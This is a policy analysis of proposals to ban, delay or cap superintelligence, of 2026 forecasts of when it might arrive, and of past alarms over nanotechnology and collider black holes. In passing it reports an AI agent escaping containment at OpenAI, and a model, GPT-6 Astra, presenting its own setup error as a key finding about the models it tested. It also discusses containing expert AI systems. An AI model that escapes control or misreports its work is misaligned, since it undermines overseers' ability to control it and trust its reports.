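Gary Marcus opposes the Sanders-Casar bill partly because its ban is permanent. He would prefer a strict standard that developers could eventually meet, and he endorsed wording by Anthony Aguirre to that effect. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* warns that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and supplant whole companies and nations. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy, but would let developers build powerful tools that lack one of the three.

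The difference between a permanent ban and a high bar could matter even though Congress can repeal a ban. Suppose that in 2045 nearly all scientists agree that someone has found a safe way to build superintelligence. Under the bill, 41 senators could probably keep the ban in force by blocking a repeal. Under a high bar, the developer would present its evidence and Congress wouldn't have to act. However, the law would need to name someone who could judge the evidence, and an official who feared blame might never approve the project.

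A high bar partly answers the worry about poor understanding, because the restriction would end once understanding improved. It doesn't answer people who think superintelligence is distant or impossible, because the bar would apply from the first day. Marcus's other objection, that the bill is unilateral, would apply equally to a bar that only American companies had to clear.

### Delaying until 2040

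In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*. In its scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centres that both can inspect. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. From the early 2030s, companies would train better systems under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, everyone would pause, with systems at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems, working under guard, would then try to find out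 how to make a superintelligence safe.

The plan's supporters worry about going too slowly as well as too fast. Arms agreements tend to collapse, as New START did when it expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to build something decisive after just over a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until small laboratories could train dangerous systems. A permanent ban would have to survive all of this indefinitely, which is a good reason to have some way of ending it. But if nobody had solved the safety problem by 2040, the plan would let the pause continue, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

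Kokotajlo also wants the deal to be reversible. If it collapsed after several years, countries could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and it would go faster than if they had never paused. He would therefore have them destroy the data centres built since the deal. It's hard to imagine governments doing this just when they had stopped trusting each other. The group gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen.

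This design is the best one for people who think superintelligence is too poorly understood, because it specifies who would do the learning during the delay. But it depends heavily on containing the expert systems, and the break-ins of summer 2026 suggest that companies are still far from good enough at that.

The deal is much less useful to people who think superintelligence is distant. Astral Codex Ten admits that if AI is on track to produce only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". Even then, the deal would burden companies. The monitoring equipment might add only 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre, but companies would also have to publish nearly all their research.

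The plan also conflicts with the Sanders-Casar bill, which would outlaw the systems that the plan relies on to make superintelligence safe. Those systems would be as good as the best human experts. They would count as superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, which covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. They would probably also meet the slightly higher threshold in the bill as introduced, because they would outperform most people. Supporters of the bill and of the plan do agree that the current race should stop.

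### Limits that move

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

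Altman and Brockman have changed their tone. In 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, they and Sutskever called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult" and said it would take something like global surveillance. Now Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But their proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI can get doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026). That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped. But the proposal still leaves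 out most of what a rule for the whole industry would need.

Its most concrete part is the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For a text of *N* words or word fragments, the model's average loss *L* and its perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

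Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a set value.

A limit on perplexity has an important advantage over limits on compute, which become outdated as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm let a company reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity limit would still apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

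Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. He also argued that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

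Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence about the size of this gap. It compared models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier (plausible range 35–75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a fixed perplexity limit would make a year's progress take about two years. The limit might slow these companies even less, because they would move money and staff into reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit alone would therefore delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

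Perplexity also doesn't measure how capable AI is "relative to people". In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models were better than humans at predicting the next word, though those models were not superintelligent. Companies would need other tests to decide what level of perplexity was too dangerous.

A limit that moves over time could satisfy people who think superintelligence is distant, if it started well above today's models. Altman and Brockman want to base the limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, which might put it much lower. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce than a vague definition, but choosing the number requires knowledge that Ball says nobody has.

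Voluntary limits can also be very small. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may be enough to notice an obvious fault, but not to solve the problems that Kokotajlo thinks could take a decade. *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* (Mink) reports that Pachocki himself called in September for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

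| Design | What starts the restriction | What lifts it | Meanings of "premature" it answers | Meanings it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (Tegmark) | a credible risk of a listed harm | evidence that satisfies independent experts | incoherent; partly too poorly understood | impossible; distant |
| If-then duties (Karnofsky) | a measured capability | the required safeguards | impossible; distant; mostly incoherent | too poorly understood |
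| High bar (Marcus) | the law taking effect | evidence that meets the bar | partly too poorly understood | incoherent; impossible; distant |
| Delay to 2040 (AI Futures Project) | a deal between the US and China | a solution to the safety problem | too poorly understood | impossible; distant; partly incoherent |
| Moving limits (Altman and Brockman) | a model reaching the current limit | safeguards good enough for the next step | impossible and distant, if the first limit is high; partly incoherent | too poorly understood |

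If-then duties and approval requirements would work well together. A developer would need approval only after its systems had shown a listed capability, so the law would place little burden on developers while AI remained weak. This would still depend on tests detecting the capability in time.

### Expiry dates and reviews

Legislators could add an expiry or review date to any of these designs. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed day unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires legislators or an official body to reconsider the law by a fixed day, but the law continues if they do nothing. This difference matters because legislatures often do nothing. The US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, when Congress failed to renew it.

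A sunset clause appeals to people who think superintelligence is distant, because the ban would expire without a repeal if the danger never appeared. But if they are right, the ban would have to survive repeated renewals before it was useful. Suppose a ban lasts ten years at a time and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. Covering fifty years would take four renewals, and the chance that all four pass is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of having no ban when superintelligence becomes possible.

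Expiry dates don't guarantee careful thought. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and they hold a review conference every five years. When they extended it indefinitely in 1995, they had 25 years of experience with it.

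A review clause is safer than an expiry date for the ban on superintelligence itself, because an accidental lapse could be much harder to correct than a few unnecessary years of prohibition. An expiry date suits the parts of the Sanders-Casar bill that would bind companies today, especially the pause, because it would force Congress to update the pause's compute threshold or drop it.

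## How near superintelligence is

Legislators choosing among these designs need some idea of when superintelligence might arrive, because a ban that expires after ten years suits a danger six years away much better than one forty years away. Forecasts from 2026 vary widely. Some people expect superintelligence next year, while the median member of an expert panel doesn't expect even a weaker kind of AI until 2050. The gap is partly real disagreement and partly the result of people answering different questions.

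### Forecasts made in 2026

The latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May. They estimated when a commercially available AI system would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

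These dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance that it arrives by 2039 drops from 25% to about 20% (0.8 × 0.25), and the year by which the chance reaches 50% moves from 2050 to the late 2050s. These adjusted figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most panellists would *agree* that such a system exists, which could be years after somebody builds it. Such questions are easy to misread. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute revised its account of an earlier question after critics found an error related to the same framing.

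The AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, expects much faster progress if nobody slows it down. Its mid-2026 update concentrates on an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that the speed-up programmers get from AI, minus one, doubles at regular intervals. The time left is then

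$$t = d \, \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Here *u* is today's speed-up, *U* is the speed-up at which the automated coder exists, and *d* is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, uses 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*. This gives about 21 months, or roughly spring 2028.

The answer depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 in an April survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from the low end of a study by the evaluation group METR, as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would lengthen the wait to nearly four years. The full model has many more parts, and one of its three forecasters gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Superintelligence would come later, after an AI that matches top experts at virtually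 all cognitive tasks.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also gives a 10–20% chance of a rapid intelligence explosion within three years that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful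 enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

*The AI expectations gap* reports Anthropic's October 2026 surveys, in which 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Neither figure is a forecast of superintelligence, since such a discovery requires a much narrower range of abilities. An AI could make one in chemistry and still be unable to run a small business.

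| Forecaster | When in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May | beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May | the same | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| One forecaster at the AI Futures Project | mid-year | automated coder | 60% by January 2030 |
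| Patel | November | at least equals the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil (Patel) | November | full automation | median 2040 |
| Erdil (Patel) | November | intelligence explosion, giving AI better than any expert | 10–20% within three years |
| Kokotajlo (Patel) | November | the same | over 50% |
| Christiano (Mowshowitz) | November | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

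### Why the dates are so far apart

None of these milestones quite meets the Statement's definition of superintelligence. The panel's is clearly weaker, since a system could beat nine in ten professionals at everything and still lose to the best. If the panel is right about 2050, superintelligence would arrive after that, though perhaps not long after if those systems were good at AI research. Patel's milestone is closer to the definition, but an AI that only equalled the best experts would not greatly outperform them.

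The forecasts also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project and Christiano describe what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, while the panel could allow for regulation, wars and public opposition. A forecast that assumes no ban is more useful to someone deciding whether to pass one. Otherwise, a panellist might give a late date because they expect governments to intervene, and a legislator might take that date as a reason not to intervene.

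The forecasts also depend on who was asked. People who join Anthropic are more likely than most to have already expected powerful AI, and their employer benefits if investors believe in it. But they also use unreleased models every day, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. The panel is broader, but many of its members probably follow AI less closely. They also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which were a large part of why Patel changed his mind.

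Kokotajlo and Erdil would disagree even if everyone used the same definitions, because they differ on how far AI can improve itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. In the fast scenario, ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably be fully automated by the end of 2027, and that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

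### Mathematics and benchmarks

The most dramatic evidence of progress comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Patel points out that in 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

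These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures without asking anyone. Nobody can check a business strategy or a peace agreement that way. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, says there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

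Patel answers that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want a method that works. He thinks researchers could have invented the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed. If so, persistence and wide reading may be enough to produce large advances. This is a good argument, but AI researchers can't try ideas nearly as freely as a mathematical agent can. A training experiment can take weeks and thousands of chips, while a proof checker runs quickly on little compute.

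Benchmark scores have risen at the same speed. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the model in its title. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch reissued the benchmark in June 2026, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the corrections raised scores across the board. But no plausible correction would account for a rise of more than 90 points.

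ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1%. Six months later, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. But scores depend heavily on the setup around the model. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Since people could already solve every game, even a perfect score shows an AI catching up with humans at this task, not greatly outperforming them.

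A high overall score can also hide uneven abilities. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's general index of capabilities but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.1's successor "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). His definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. It leaves out dealing with other people, which a superintelligence would also have to do better than everyone.

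### AI that speeds up AI research

If recursive self-improvement is starting, AI companies should be improving their models faster than before. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 looking for such a speed-up. Its researchers reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

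Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

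Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it took no payment for the work.

A doubled pace matters, but it doesn't show how far away superintelligence is. If superintelligence were 20 years away at the old pace, it would be 10 years away at double that pace, and much closer only if the pace kept rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI,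 so the record of AI driving the acceleration is short. A doubling is also consistent with Ramez Naam's estimate that the self-improvement loop is still 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

OpenAI's own figures, published in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, give a better idea of what AI can do without help. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, presumably picking ones they thought the agents had a reasonable chance of completing, so the percentage for all research work of that length could be lower. A task that takes a few hours is also only a small part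 of a research project that lasts for months.

Patel gives similar figures for use. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI coding most went from about $1,000 of it a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Spending shows that researchers find the tools valuable, but it could rise sevenfold while their output rises much less.

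Even specialists find it hard to say how close AI is to automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for if-then duties, which depend on such measurements.

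### Where AI still fails

Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met this standard on any task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the earlier round, in October, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. For example, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A junior researcher might make the same mistake, but a good one would notice it, and so should a superintelligence.

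This is strong evidence that superintelligence does not exist yet, but much weaker evidence that it is far away. An AI that meets 95% of the requirements for a task still fails it, so a model can improve a lot before it passes more tasks. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so "none on any task" partly reflects which tasks were left. The best average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, when Epoch tested Fable 5.2.

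The Remote Labor Index measures something similar with freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web design. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that increase came from better software around the models. A system that greatly outperformed all humans would score close to 100%, so current agents are still far from that level, but less than two years ago AI systems scored just 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

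### How good past forecasts were

People have been predicting human-level machines too early for nearly 70 years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, but hospitals still employ them ten years later.

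Company leaders have made the same mistake more recently. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Nothing close to that existed by then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. About a year remains before the later deadline.

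Forecasts have also been far too cautious. In August 2021 professional forecasters expected the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year, and AI did so within about a year. This should make us trust the panel's forecasts of slow progress somewhat less, though it doesn't prove that this forecast was bad, since events with a 6% chance do happen.

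In the panel's spring survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, with more than seven months of the year left.

In recent years, forecasters have mostly expected AI to pass tests with clear answers later than it did, and to do whole jobs sooner than it has. Superintelligence would require both abilities, so someone who extrapolates from mathematics will probably expect it too soon, because the hardest parts of many jobs have no clear answers. Extrapolating from radiology could lead someone to expect it too late if AI research turns out to be more like mathematics, since an AI that was good at AI research could help to fix AI's other weaknesses.

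The AI Futures Project has checked its predictions against events more carefully than most forecasters have. By the project's own grading, AI has advanced at about 70–90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario was slightly too fast, but far more accurate than a prediction of no great change would have been. The grading covers only the early part of the scenario, before the intelligence explosion, so we can't infer from it whether the explosion will happen.

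Individual forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group who moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, mostly towards later ones in 2025, and towards earlier ones again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. A law designed around any forecaster's median date could look badly timed within months.

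### The chance of an early arrival

Whether to ban superintelligence now depends more on the chance that it arrives in the next several years than on the median forecast date. Suppose two forecasters both give 2045 as their median, but one thinks arrival before 2040 is very unlikely and the other gives a 15% chance of arrival by 2031. If a ban takes five years to negotiate and bring into force, the first can reasonably tell legislators to wait, while for the second even starting today might be too late. The chance of early arrival needed to justify a ban depends on the ban's drawbacks and on what people would learn by waiting.

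Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI, and his median date of 2040 for full automation suggests more than a decade of warning. But a median doesn't show how likely much earlier progress is. The same forecast gives a 10–20% chance of AI better than any human expert within three years, which is less time than it took to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force.

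## Past alarms over technologies and harms that never came

Some sceptics point out that people have often predicted catastrophes from new technologies, and that these usually didn't happen. Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at ITIF, made a careful version of this argument in a statement to a US Senate forum, comparing fears of "God-like AI" with earlier fears that a particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Omaar thought it would have been misguided to halt physics research over that possibility, but added that the absence of a catastrophe was no reason to ignore potential risks. Omaar suggested creating an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to watch for AGI and prepare a response.

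A feared harm can fail to happen for several reasons. People may never build the technology, in which case a ban would have prevented no harm, but nobody learns whether the technology was dangerous. They may build it and find that it is harmless, which means the fear was mistaken. Or they may prevent the harm by building it carefully, which is an argument for more care.

### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his worst case, runaway copies would consume the living world, turning it into "grey goo". The danger came from repeated doubling. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours, and with enough raw material the copies would outweigh the Earth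 in less than two days. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had described this scenario because he feared the public would be too taken with the benefits to consider the risks.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider audience in Wired magazine in 2000. Physicists had once convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, but he changed his mind after learning of progress in molecular electronics. He thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years, and he wanted people to give up developing the most dangerous technologies.

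In January 2003 *The Big Down*, a report by the Canadian campaign group ETC Group, argued that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed", even in the laboratory, until society had understood and assessed it. The group also wanted a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as the tiny particles in some cosmetics. Nanotechnology officials told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that the report raised important questions but that its recommendations were misguided. Another group objected that a global shutdown would drive the research underground, according to Nanotechnology Now. When newspapers learned that Prince Charles had read the report, they ran front-page stories about grey goo, although ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* points out that only four of the report's 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing.

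The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. It also rejected a moratorium on nanomaterials, but advised people to avoid releasing loose nanoparticles into the environment until researchers knew more about them. ETC Group's concern about nanoparticles was therefore better supported than the more widely publicized fear of self-replicating machines.

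By then Drexler had revised his view. He and Chris Phoenix argued that desktop factories with tiny fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of free-floating replicators, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", though he still thought the laws of physics allowed it. He worried more about deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy later concluded that someone would have to design such machines deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether anyone could.

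The technology did not arrive, but precaution had little to do with that. Governments did not adopt the laboratory ban and, by Drexler's account, researchers had started dropping small replicators from their designs more than a decade earlier. The case shows that people can spend years worrying about a machine that nobody has a good reason to build, but not that the machine would have been safe.

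It also does not vindicate everyone who called assemblers impossible. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a molecular tool's "fingers" would be too fat to manoeuvre single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. The experiments in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) seem to have got round this problem. The tool carries two carbon atoms as part of its own structure. These atoms bond to a prepared spot on a silicon surface and detach from the tool when it pulls away (Future Timeline, 2026). Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* stresses that this is not a molecular assembler, and it is nowhere near grey goo. But it suggests that Smalley had ruled out only one method.

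### Black holes at the collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Some theories predicted that it might produce microscopic black holes. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the project. The European Court of Human Rights refused another group's request for an emergency order. The collider started up on 10 September. About two weeks later the judge in Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the machine was safe.

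Physicists based their main argument for the safety of colliders on cosmic rays. These particles from space have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, we would expect many of these bodies to be gone. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough to stay.

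Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this difficulty in 2008 by combining several arguments. Some theories predict that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and ordinary matter would then slow it down, so cosmic rays should already have left such black holes inside the Earth. If it also lost its charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still be dense enough to stop it. Any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars too, yet astronomers can see very old ones.

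Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, praised this use of several arguments, because a later one still protects us if an earlier one fails. But they also identified a general problem with tiny calculated risks. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its reasoning is sound, and the reasoning might be wrong. Let *r* be the risk that the report calculates, *f* the chance that its argument is flawed, and *q* the chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then

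$$R = (1 - f)\,r + f\,q$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times what the report calculated.

Collider safety analyses have contained mistakes of this kind. One analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument, which they then repaired. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes another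 Brookhaven analysis, which gave an upper limit on the risk of one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called it comfortable. After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the paper, a revised version changed the limit to one in 50,000 and no longer offered an opinion on how much risk was acceptable.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability of disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, with 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified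 so low a figure, and wanted more analysis before CERN relied on the safety report.

The weak point is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the safety argument is flawed. Even if the argument that black holes from the LHC are harmless was wrong, they could be harmless for reasons no one had thought of. Ord and colleagues also had to explain why their reasoning doesn't forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They replied that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it. This is reasonable, but it means their reasoning applies to a speculative danger only if it has some plausible mechanism.

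The Large Hadron Collider has run without causing the catastrophe that some people feared. Precaution doesn't explain this, because the safety studies didn't lead to a less dangerous machine. So anyone who was sure that the collider would destroy the world was wrong.

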